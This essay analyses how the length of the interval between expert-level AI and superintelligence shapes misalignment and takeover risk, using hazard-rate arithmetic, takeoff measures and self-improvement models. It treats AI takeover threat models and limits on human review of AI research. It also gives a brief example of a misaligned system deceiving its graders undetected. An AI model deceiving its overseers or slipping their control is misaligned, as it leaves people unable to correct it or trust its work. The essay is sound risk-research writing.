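# How the time between early transformative AI and superintelligence affects when misalignment risk peaks

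## The two stages and the question of where risk peaks

AI that can do most of the work of human researchers may arrive some time before AI that far exceeds human ability. People who study the risks of advanced AI often treat these as two milestones. Humans could lose control of AI systems at either one, but a system at the later milestone could do far more and would be far harder to check. The time between the milestones affects both the total risk and how much of it falls at each.

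Two futures could contain the same AI systems but differ in how quickly they arrive. In both, a company builds AI that can do its own researchers' jobs, and the descendants of that AI become far more capable than any person. If this transition takes four months, the company hardly has time to learn what its human-level systems are like before something much stronger replaces them. If it takes ten years, human-level systems spread through companies, armies and laboratories, and safety researchers have a decade to study them. A natural guess is that nearly all the danger in the four-month future comes at the end, while a good part of the danger in the ten-year future comes earlier. Whether this guess is right depends on which events mark the start and end of the transition, and on what it means for risk to "peak".

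The same group has described both a short interval and a long one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI agents greatly speed up AI research by mid-2027 and misaligned superintelligence exists by the end of that year. In July 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. If human-level AI came before 2030, the interval would then be more than ten years. AISafety.info, an introductory site on the subject, says that nobody knows how long the interval will be, but that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion run over years rather than centuries.

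### The terms

*Early transformative AI* is AI at about the level of human experts. It can do much or all of AI research and can change the economy, but it is not far beyond the best humans. *Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The *interval* is the period between the two, and it is the *first stage* of risk. *Takeoff* is the growth of AI ability during the interval. The *second stage* is the arrival of superintelligence, which ends the interval.

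*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a company trains a system to write good research code, but the system learns to seek high marks from its graders instead. It may then deceive the graders when it can do so undetected. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Many misaligned systems would never cause a takeover, because they are too weak or because people notice the misalignment and switch them off.

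Takeover might become possible well before superintelligence, or only long after it. In the discussion under the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one commenter defines "takeover capable AIs" as the first set of AI systems that coordinate with each other and could take over the world if they wanted to. The commenter acknowledges that when such systems first appear depends not only on the AI but also on who is in government and how well institutions can fight a rogue system. The first stage therefore has its own takeover risk, even without superintelligence.

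### Where the interval begins

One way to define the early stage is by how useful AI is to the companies that build it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an essay on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, defines "3x AIs" as systems that are as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster. The baseline is staff with only the AI that was public in January 2023, and the definition allows the company a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the new systems into its work.

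The tripling applies only to labour. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so three times the labour on the same chips gives less than three times the progress. Purely as an illustration, if the rate of progress were proportional to the square root of labour with a fixed stock of chips, 3x AIs would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The same essay describes a much higher threshold, "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Such AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task that a person could do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than about five times as much. In a later comment, the essay's author regrets leaving out a level for AI that can fully automate AI research. That level probably comes somewhat earlier, because dominating experts at everything also requires fixing weaknesses that matter little for AI research, such as poor vision.

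The expert threshold is hard to apply because some experts have job-specific knowledge that no AI would have on its first day. An engineer in the chip supply chain, for example, may know things about one particular operation that an AI would have to be taught. A commenter on the essay argues that AI might need a month of instruction to take over such a job, and so might miss the threshold long after it had overtaken people at everything important. Commenters also expect AI abilities to be uneven, so by the time AI beats experts at its worst task, it should be far ahead of them at most others. A strict reading would therefore place the start of the interval after much of it had already passed. The author now uses a looser threshold, which requires only that an employer would prefer the AI to any human expert if narrow job-specific experience were set aside.

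METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses a standard close to the higher threshold. It reserves "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts, including complicated projects that last for months. Other definitions depend on AI's effects on the world rather than its skills. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* collects definitions of "transformative AI", including one that requires AI to account for most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.

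If takeoff is fast, a definition of early transformative AI by its economic effect could place its start after superintelligence has arrived. One participant in the discussion of "slow" takeoff does not expect world output to grow by anything like 25% a year before AI is already very superhuman, provided that software improvements drive the takeoff and nobody deliberately slows it. Definitions by ability avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them here.

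Even among definitions based on ability, the choice of starting point can change the interval's length by a factor of several. If AI that dominates top experts arrives fourteen months after 3x AIs, and superintelligence arrives four months after that, the interval lasts eighteen months counted from 3x AIs but four months counted from expert-dominating AI. A takeover in the tenth month after 3x AIs arrive would fall within the first stage under the first definition and before it under the second. "Early transformative AI" can refer to anything between these two thresholds, so any figure for the interval's length needs a stated starting point.

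### Where it ends

Superintelligence is also loosely defined. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves open how much "vastly" is and whether the comparison is with one person or many. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), compares superintelligence with organisations. By its definition, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The report limits those experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, and without a limit they could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and using it.

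Genewein and colleagues also start from a different point. They use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they place a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. Early transformative AI, as defined above, is therefore already past their starting point. They treat ability as a continuum, expect real systems to be more capable in some areas than others, and decline to draw exact lines. That seems right, but it means that anyone who measures the interval has to choose where on the continuum it starts and ends.

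Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of this vocabulary, put the end point higher still. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the rival usages, quotes his definition of strong superintelligence: "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock time from roughly human-level AI to that point:

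- a *fast* takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days;
- a *moderate* takeoff lasts months or years;
- a *slow* takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

*Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, gives the same ranges. AI Impacts, a research group, also gives them, but complains that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

Bostrom's classes don't separate the two futures well, because four months is a moderate takeoff and ten years is on the border between moderate and slow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. This makes the four-month future fast and the ten-year future slow, and both words have roughly these meanings from here on. Some writers also use "slow" to mean that progress is smooth, but AI could improve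 smoothly and still get from expert level to superintelligence within a year.

### Hazard rate, state risk and step risk

The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If it stays constant at *p* per year, the probability of a catastrophe within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 2% a year, this is 2% over one year and about 18.3% over ten. The ten-year figure is less than 20% because the 2% risk in each later year applies only if no catastrophe has happened before then.

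A *state risk* accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, while a *step risk* comes once, in the transition from one condition to another. A patient with a weak artery faces both. The artery could burst in any year, so the total risk grows the longer the patient waits. Surgery would repair the artery but could itself be fatal, and the patient faces that danger once, whether the surgery comes this year or in five years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly likens superintelligence as a whole to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

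The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom. According to the entry, there is some reason to get out of a state risk quickly, other things being equal, but no general presumption for or against delaying a step risk. (The patient might do well to wait if surgeons are getting better, but badly if the artery is getting weaker.) The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

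That classification fits if we treat the arrival of advanced AI as a single event, but if we divide it into two stages, it involves both kinds of risk. The first stage is mostly a state risk, because every month that possibly misaligned human-level systems are at work brings further chances for something to go irreversibly wrong. The second is mostly a step risk, because superintelligence arrives only once. This division is approximate, since the first use of human-level AI is itself a small step risk, and the hazard rate may not stay constant over the years that follow.

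In his book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the reading group. But a world in which millions of expert-level AI systems do much of the research is a different state, and its hazard rate could be much higher. Applying his comparison to the interval therefore requires a new argument.

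### Two meanings of "risk peaks"

The claim that risk peaks at superintelligence might mean that the hazard rate is highest then, or that more of the total probability of catastrophe falls at the arrival of superintelligence than in the interval before it. These two meanings are easy to confuse, and the peak can fall at a different stage depending on which one is used.

Suppose the hazard rate is 2% a year throughout the first stage, or about 0.17% a month. Suppose superintelligence then arrives over one month, and the chance of catastrophe in that month is 10% if none has happened before. These invented numbers are the same in both futures.

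| Length of the interval | Hazard rate in the first stage | Hazard rate as superintelligence arrives | Probability of catastrophe in the first stage | Probability of catastrophe in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 0.17% a month | 10% a month | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten years | 0.17% a month | 10% a month | 18.3% | 8.2% |

Whether the interval is four months or ten years, the hazard rate peaks in the second stage, at about sixty times its first-stage level. The second stage accounts for about 94% of the total probability of catastrophe if the interval is four months. If it is ten years, the first stage accounts for about 69%, though each month of it is far less dangerous than the month in which superintelligence arrives. The second-stage probability in the ten-year case is 8.2% rather than 10% because in 18.3% of cases the catastrophe has already happened during the first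 stage.

The example fixes the danger of superintelligence at 10% however long people have had to prepare, but a decade of safety research might cut that figure substantially. The example therefore does not show that a long interval is worse. A proper model of the two stages has to let both the hazard rate and the step risk vary with the length of the interval.

A company deciding when to have its best people watching should look at the hazard rate. The shares matter more for deciding whether a longer interval is worth having, or how to split effort between the stages. When the danger comes as a step, the hazard rate depends on how long the step takes. If the same 10% risk is spread over a year instead of a month, the rate drops to about 0.9% a month, although superintelligence is exactly as likely to end in catastrophe as before. The shares stay the same as long as the whole year still counts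 as the arrival of superintelligence, but they change if someone redraws the line between the stages, so the blurred ends of the interval are a problem for this measure too.

From here on, risk "peaks" in whichever stage holds the larger share of the total probability of catastrophe, unless the hazard rate is specified. A catastrophe counts toward the stage in which takeover happens, even if its causes arose earlier.

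## Measuring the interval in calendar time, AI progress or research effort

The interval can be measured in calendar time, in how much AI improves, or in how much research gets done, so people who agree about where it starts and ends can still disagree about whether it is long. These measures tend to move together when humans do the research. They diverge once AI systems take it over, because a company might then do years' worth of research in a week, while a law could take as long to pass as it does now.

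### Calendar time

Calendar time matters for anything that depends on people or physical construction. If a country votes every four years, a five-year interval must include an election, but a six-month interval has about a one-in-eight chance of including one. Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Better computing hardware also typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

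Some dangers speed up more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines, where AI could accelerate the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. A shorter interval therefore hurts the defender more. In computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly digital, the two sides might keep pace.

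In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect such a period to bring hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. If that century of progress took five years, governments would have to deal with twenty years' worth of new technology every year, with no more parliamentary sessions than usual.

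### AI progress

The amount of AI progress in the interval indicates how different the last system is from the ones people have already studied. We can measure this progress in model generations or in multiples of effective compute. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of the algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Effective compute rises ninefold if a company doubles its spending on its largest run, gets 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and makes its algorithms three times as efficient.

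Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a way to convert these multiples into years of AI progress. Effective compute for AI training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so each further factor of ten counts as one year of progress. A thousandfold rise in six weeks would therefore count as three years of progress.

The number of AI generations matters separately from the total increase in compute because people learn from systems that exist. A company could increase effective compute a millionfold in six steps of 10x, with five intermediate systems for people to learn from, or in two steps of 1,000x, with only one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that larger jumps per release would take away society's chances to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful AI.

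Ord also separates *generation time*, the time AI takes to build a better successor, from *doubling time*, which also depends on how much each generation improves. If each generation takes one month and doubles ability, the doubling time is the same as if each takes two months and quadruples it. But the second case gives researchers half as many new systems to examine over the same period, and a chart of doubling times would not show this.

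Neither count directly measures what a system is like. Ord observes that people don't generally agree on what intelligence is, and that many recent models track the efficiency of AI instead. Such a model can show a company running more and more copies of an expert-level researcher without showing the researcher getting any smarter. A tenfold rise in effective compute might therefore produce a system much like the last one, or one that fails in new ways.

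### Research effort

Research effort is the amount of research done during the interval, measured in human-equivalent researcher-years. If *N* AI researchers, each as good as a human expert, work at *s* times human speed for *T* years, they supply *N* × *s* × *T* researcher-years. The share that goes to safety is one limit on how much safety work can happen before superintelligence.

Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. One million AI researchers working at human speed would do about 19,000 researcher-years of work in a week, which would take a staff of 5,000 nearly four years.

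In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into a single measure of research effort, which accounts for the chips that experiments need. They can then use historical data on human research to predict the effect of AI research, but only by assuming that all these inputs interact with existing algorithms in the same way. This convenient assumption may be wrong, because human researchers built today's methods with far more chips per head than a workforce of millions of AI researchers would have.

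### Serial time and parallel labour

Adding researchers speeds up only the work that many of them can do at once, which is called *parallel labour*. *Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must happen in order because each depends on the result of the one before. A project takes roughly *S* + *W*/*N* months, where *S* is its serial time in months, *W* is its parallel labour in researcher-months, and *N* is the number of researchers.

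Suppose a safety project requires 12,000 researcher-months of work that can be done in parallel, then a three-month training run, and then a month for human experts to examine the trained model. With 1,000 researchers, the project takes 12 + 4 = 16 months. With a million, the parallel work takes about nine hours, but the project still takes four months. If superintelligence is one month away, a million AI researchers cannot finish the project in time.

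In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, compares AI research with a robot factory. He argues that no number of today's engineers could join the factory and double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI experiments likewise contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any one of them. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results.

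Trammell thinks these limits can be loosened. A good enough simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and faster chips would shorten each experiment. AI researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment logs immediately. He expects this to allow a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. He says hardly anyone has studied how fast that number would rise afterward.

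Training runs are the clearest serial step in AI development. Chan and colleagues say that they can currently take three months or more, though companies may be able to shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Forethought examined the delay in a research note it labels as rough, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In its spreadsheet model, a software intelligence explosion still happens, but the need to retrain makes it take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if that run lasts 30 days.

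Faster AI thinking shortens only some of these steps. An AI that thinks at ten times human speed could finish in one month a chain of reasoning that would take a human ten. Thinking faster would not by itself shorten a training run, and a human reviewer would still read the AI's report at human speed.

### The same progress in six months and in five years

Suppose that effective compute must rise a millionfold to get from early transformative AI to superintelligence. This equals six years of progress at the recent pace. It also equals six generations of AI, if each has ten times the effective compute of the previous one. The same progress takes six months of calendar time in one future and five years in another.

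In both futures the company runs 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert and ten times as fast. It also employs 200 people who each spend 2,000 hours a year reviewing the AI researchers' work. One kind of safety study takes three months because it includes a training run and a human inspection. These figures are invented, and the AI workforce stays the same size to keep the arithmetic simple.

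| Quantity | Six months | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 1,000,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Model generations | 6 | 6 |
| Time per generation | 1 month | 10 months |
| AI research effort | 500,000 researcher-years | 5,000,000 researcher-years |
| Total human review | 200,000 hours | 2,000,000 hours |
| Human review per generation | about 33,000 hours | about 333,000 hours |
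| Human review per AI researcher-year | 24 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Three-month studies that fit one after another | 2 | 20 |

The final system is equally far from the first in both futures, measured in effective compute or in generations, but people can learn more about the systems in between in the five-year future. A study that starts with the first system ends just as the third successor arrives in the six-month future, while in the five-year future researchers can finish three such studies, each building on the last, before the first successor appears.

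More AI researchers could make up for only part of this. If the six-month company ran a million of them instead of 100,000, it would get the same 5,000,000 researcher-years as the five-year company. But it would still have time for only two successive studies, and human review would fall to 2.4 minutes per AI researcher-year.

The time available to review each year of AI work stays at 24 minutes because a longer interval gives people more hours to review but also gives the AI researchers more time to produce work. Whether this matters depends on what the humans contribute, and *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two possibilities. In the additive model, alignment takes a certain amount of research, and humans and AI systems each supply part of it, so the 200 reviewers add almost nothing to 500,000 researcher-years. In the multiplicative model, human experts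 mostly direct and supervise the AI researchers, so their capacity for oversight increasingly limits how much of the AI work is useful. In that model, having only 24 minutes to check a year's work is a serious problem in both futures.

The example also leaves open why the same AI workforce needs ten times as long in one future. The company might have put most of its AI researchers on safety, or they might have spent much of the five years waiting for chips. A longer interval can also mean the same amount of research with closer supervision. If the company had stretched the interval by running only 10,000 AI researchers, total research effort would be 500,000 researcher-years in both futures, and each AI researcher-year in the longer one would get four hours of human review.

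### Measures taken from the outside world

Other measures of takeoff are based on its effects outside AI companies. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

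Kokotajlo checked for AI Impacts whether growth has ever accelerated as abruptly as it would in a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. He looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain because the records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution does not qualify. A fast takeoff would therefore have hardly any precedent.

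Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* turns Christiano's idea into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then eight, then two, then one, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. The ratios don't depend on arbitrary start and end dates, but he admits they are harder to think about than a number of years.

Christiano's test can also mislead when AI develops gradually. According to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI might have little effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative, because the rest of the economy is so much larger. Suppose AI's output starts tiny and grows fivefold every year for eight years, while the rest of world output grows by 3% a year. When the first one-year doubling of total output begins, AI makes up about a quarter of it, and the total has grown by only about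 half in the previous four years. The test classifies this as a fast takeoff, although AI's output grew at the same rate throughout.

Davidson's main measure is the number of years between the point where AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and the point where it could readily perform all of them, whether or not the economy has put it to use. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the workers. Davidson chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, while AI that could automate 50% might already be transforming the world. He calls the choice fairly arbitrary.

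Davidson's takeoff measure ends at about the point where the interval starts, so it doesn't give the interval's length. AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a professional is early transformative AI, and Davidson treats the time from there to superintelligence as a separate question. If AI could automate all tasks three years after it could automate 20% of them, and superintelligence arrived a year later, his takeoff would last three years and the interval about one.

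Ajeya Cotra uses progress in physical technology as her measure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to serve as end points, because it is hard to say how capable a superintelligence is without naming feats it should achieve. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year after AI automates all their intellectual work.

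Cotra describes a fast view in which AI improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman within months, and then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technology that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires automating the physical work behind AI, so the change takes years and people see signs of it earlier. She suspects that most sceptics of extreme AI risk expect no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would speed up progress only modestly, or merely keep it from slowing down.

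Cotra's measure is informative about what a superintelligence could do to the world, but on the fast view it is much less informative about the interval itself. On that view, physical technology hardly improves during the few months of the software intelligence explosion. Progress in batteries and spacecraft, for example, would look ordinary in those months and surge only once superintelligence existed.

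### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson separates *capability takeoff*, the speed at which AI abilities improve around human level, from *impact takeoff*, the speed at which AI's effects on the world grow. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might slow impact takeoff by keeping very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. Impact takeoff could also be the faster of the two, if rules kept AI's economic effect close to zero until misaligned systems suddenly seized control.

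Physical limits can also separate the two. In the growth model Davidson uses, even unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay the same. Ten times as many AI workers can design more houses but can't build them without materials and equipment. Davidson also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, and that impact takeoff can differ between areas such as the economy and the military.

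Capability takeoff is the better guide to when takeover becomes possible, which matters for dividing the risk between the two stages. Impact takeoff is the better guide to how far AI systems have spread through society by then and how much warning the public has had. Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important question but is harder to forecast because more factors influence it. A company could pass through the entire interval while growth figures looked normal, so governments that wait for an economic signal may miss the first stage.

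### Whether uneven abilities leave an interval to measure

All these measures assume that the interval has definite start and end points. AI could be far beyond humans at mathematics and hacking while still failing at tasks that an experienced researcher can do. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that human researchers can complete in hours or days. If such weaknesses persist, early transformative AI and superintelligence might arrive almost together on a strict definition of expert level, or several years apart on a loose one. Cotra already sees this effect in forecasts, where people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder form of it, which makes takeoff look longer than a stricter definition would.

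One reply is to time only the abilities that matter for the risk. If the worry is that AI will speed up its own development and then escape human control, the interval can start when AI does most AI research and end when it could defeat any human attempt to contain it. Poor performance on visual tasks need not delay either date. Different abilities will still give different lengths, perhaps two years for hacking and eight months for research, and a forecaster can report both.

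Intervals can also be compared when they have no exact start or end. Twilight, for example, clearly lasts longer in Norway than in Kenya, even though it begins and ends gradually. Inexact ends matter more for shorter intervals. If each end is uncertain by three months either way, a ten-year interval could last between nine and a half and ten and a half years, while a six-month interval could last anywhere from no time at all to a full year.

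The objection is therefore strongest for fast takeoffs. In those cases it makes more sense to state a rate. When the end points seem arbitrary, Davidson suggests asking how quickly AI abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. In the worked example, effective compute rises tenfold every month in one future and tenfold every ten months in the other. These rates differ even if nobody can agree on which month early transformative AI arrived.

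## What determines the length of the interval

Once AI systems do most AI research, any improvement to AI also improves the researchers, so progress can accelerate. But improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The length of the interval depends largely on which effect is stronger. It also depends on how soon progress starts to need things that AI can't produce through research alone, such as more chip factories.

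### The feedback loop

The usual starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

Here *k* is a constant, and *a* measures how much extra labour helps. If *a* is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for chips. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.25, the same researchers make progress at half their original pace once software is sixteen times as efficient.

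While humans do the research, the amount of research labor, *L*, depends on hiring. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency, *A*, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Each doubling of *A* therefore takes less time than the one before if *a* exceeds *b*, and more time if *b* exceeds *a*, even though the AI workforce keeps growing.

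Suppose the first doubling takes one month and, for simplicity, that the growth rate changes only between doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−(*a* − *b*)) times as long as the last.

| *a* − *b* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time for twenty doublings (about 1,000,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 days | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 0 | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
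| −0.2 | 3.5 months | 20 months | 8.4 years |

Small changes in the exponents therefore change the interval from months to years. The distance to superintelligence also matters far more when progress is slowing. If *a* − *b* is 0.2, going from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement takes six more weeks, but if it is −0.2, the same step takes nearly seven years.

In the accelerating case, with *a* − *b* at 0.2, doubling times shrink so fast that the equation gives infinite software efficiency before the end of the eighth month. A realistic model needs an upper limit on efficiency, which modelers also have to guess.

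### Evidence on whether progress would accelerate

The ratio *a*/*b* is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the ratio from the history of AI.

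Eth and Davidson first collected estimates of how fast efficiency has improved. OpenAI found that the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For language models, Epoch AI put the halving time at about eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen. The cost of running a language model of a given quality has fallen faster, halving about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling of efficiency every six months, which is fourfold a year.

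One analysis compared the pace of software improvement with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. On this view, AI that fully automates AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months, even without more chips.

The weak point in this comparison is that researchers also got many more chips over the same years. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than one would expect from the historical record. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the problem, and how much to correct for it remains one of the main disagreements about the length of the interval.

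### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. His growth model gave a median of three years to get from 20% to all, and he expected superintelligence less than a year after that. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Thomas Houlden in 2025, examines the step to superintelligence in more detail.

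The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This multiplies research labour by 900. The company has a fixed supply of chips and never pauses to let humans check what is happening. The results depend mainly on three quantities.

*The initial speed-up* is how much faster software improves as soon as AI systems start doing the research. In a survey of five human AI researchers, the average answer implied a speed-up of about ten times. Their answers about separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, implied 28 times. A simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They went below most of these estimates partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

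*The returns to research* are the ratio *a*/*b*. Davidson and Houlden estimated this ratio from data on image recognition, then adjusted it for differences between that history and a future in which AI does the research.

| Consideration | Estimate of *a*/*b* after including it |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency in image recognition for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
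| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger stocks of chips on which to find new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

*The distance to the limits of software* is how much more efficient AI could become before no further improvement is possible. Davidson and Houlden assumed that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10^28 computational operations, and that a human brain uses about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. The gap is about four factors of ten, which they widened to a range of two to six. They then argued that human learning is far from ideal because people see little data, much of it irrelevant to their work, and signals in the brain travel slowly. They added four to ten factors of ten for this,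 giving a total of six to sixteen, or six to sixteen years of AI progress at the recent pace.

The simulation draws values at random from these ranges and from a range for how much researchers hinder each other's work. It then advances one doubling at a time, as in the worked example, except that *a*/*b* falls steadily to zero as software nears its limits. In the median case, where *a*/*b* starts at 1.2, progress speeds up for only the first sixth of the way to those limits, then slows down.

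Davidson and Houlden estimated a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. For the same amounts of progress within four months, they estimated chances of 41% and 12%.

The 60% result requires a much smaller explosion than it may seem to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and chips have each recently supplied half of AI progress. Software that improves eight times as fast therefore produces four times the recent overall pace. At that pace, three years of progress takes nine months, even without further acceleration. Ten years of progress would take two and a half years, so fitting it into one year requires either further acceleration or an unusually large initial speed-up.

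The length of the interval also depends on how many years of progress separate human-level AI researchers from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the effect of a millionfold rise in effective compute, or six years of progress. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts would end with 30 million much more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap in ability between these systems and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If these systems count as superintelligence, the chance of an interval shorter than a year is between 20% and 60% in the simulation.

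Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their inputs are guesses. They use the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. They are least sure about the limits of software.

The final estimate in the table of returns depends heavily on individual judgements. Without the adjustment for improvements after the main training run, and with the later adjustments kept in proportion, it would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow from the beginning. The simulation uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both possibilities, so its results mostly reflect uncertainty about the returns. They are still useful because they give substantial probability both to intervals of a few months and to intervals of several years.

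### The AI Futures Model

The group behind *AI 2027* takes a different approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI progress through three stages:

- **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. To date it, the group extrapolates METR's time horizon, which measures how long a coding task AI can complete, in human working time.
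- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes human researchers unnecessary.
- **The intelligence explosion.** AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence and eventually the limits of intelligence. The group counts AI as superintelligent when the gap between it and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

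Early transformative AI arrives when the automated coder does, or somewhat later, so the group's forecasts of the time from the automated coder to superintelligence approximate the length of the interval.

Research taste is central because once AI writes code almost instantly, the company is limited by a shortage of chips for running experiments, and it can go faster mainly by choosing better experiments. The third stage therefore depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even if chips and coding ability stay the same.

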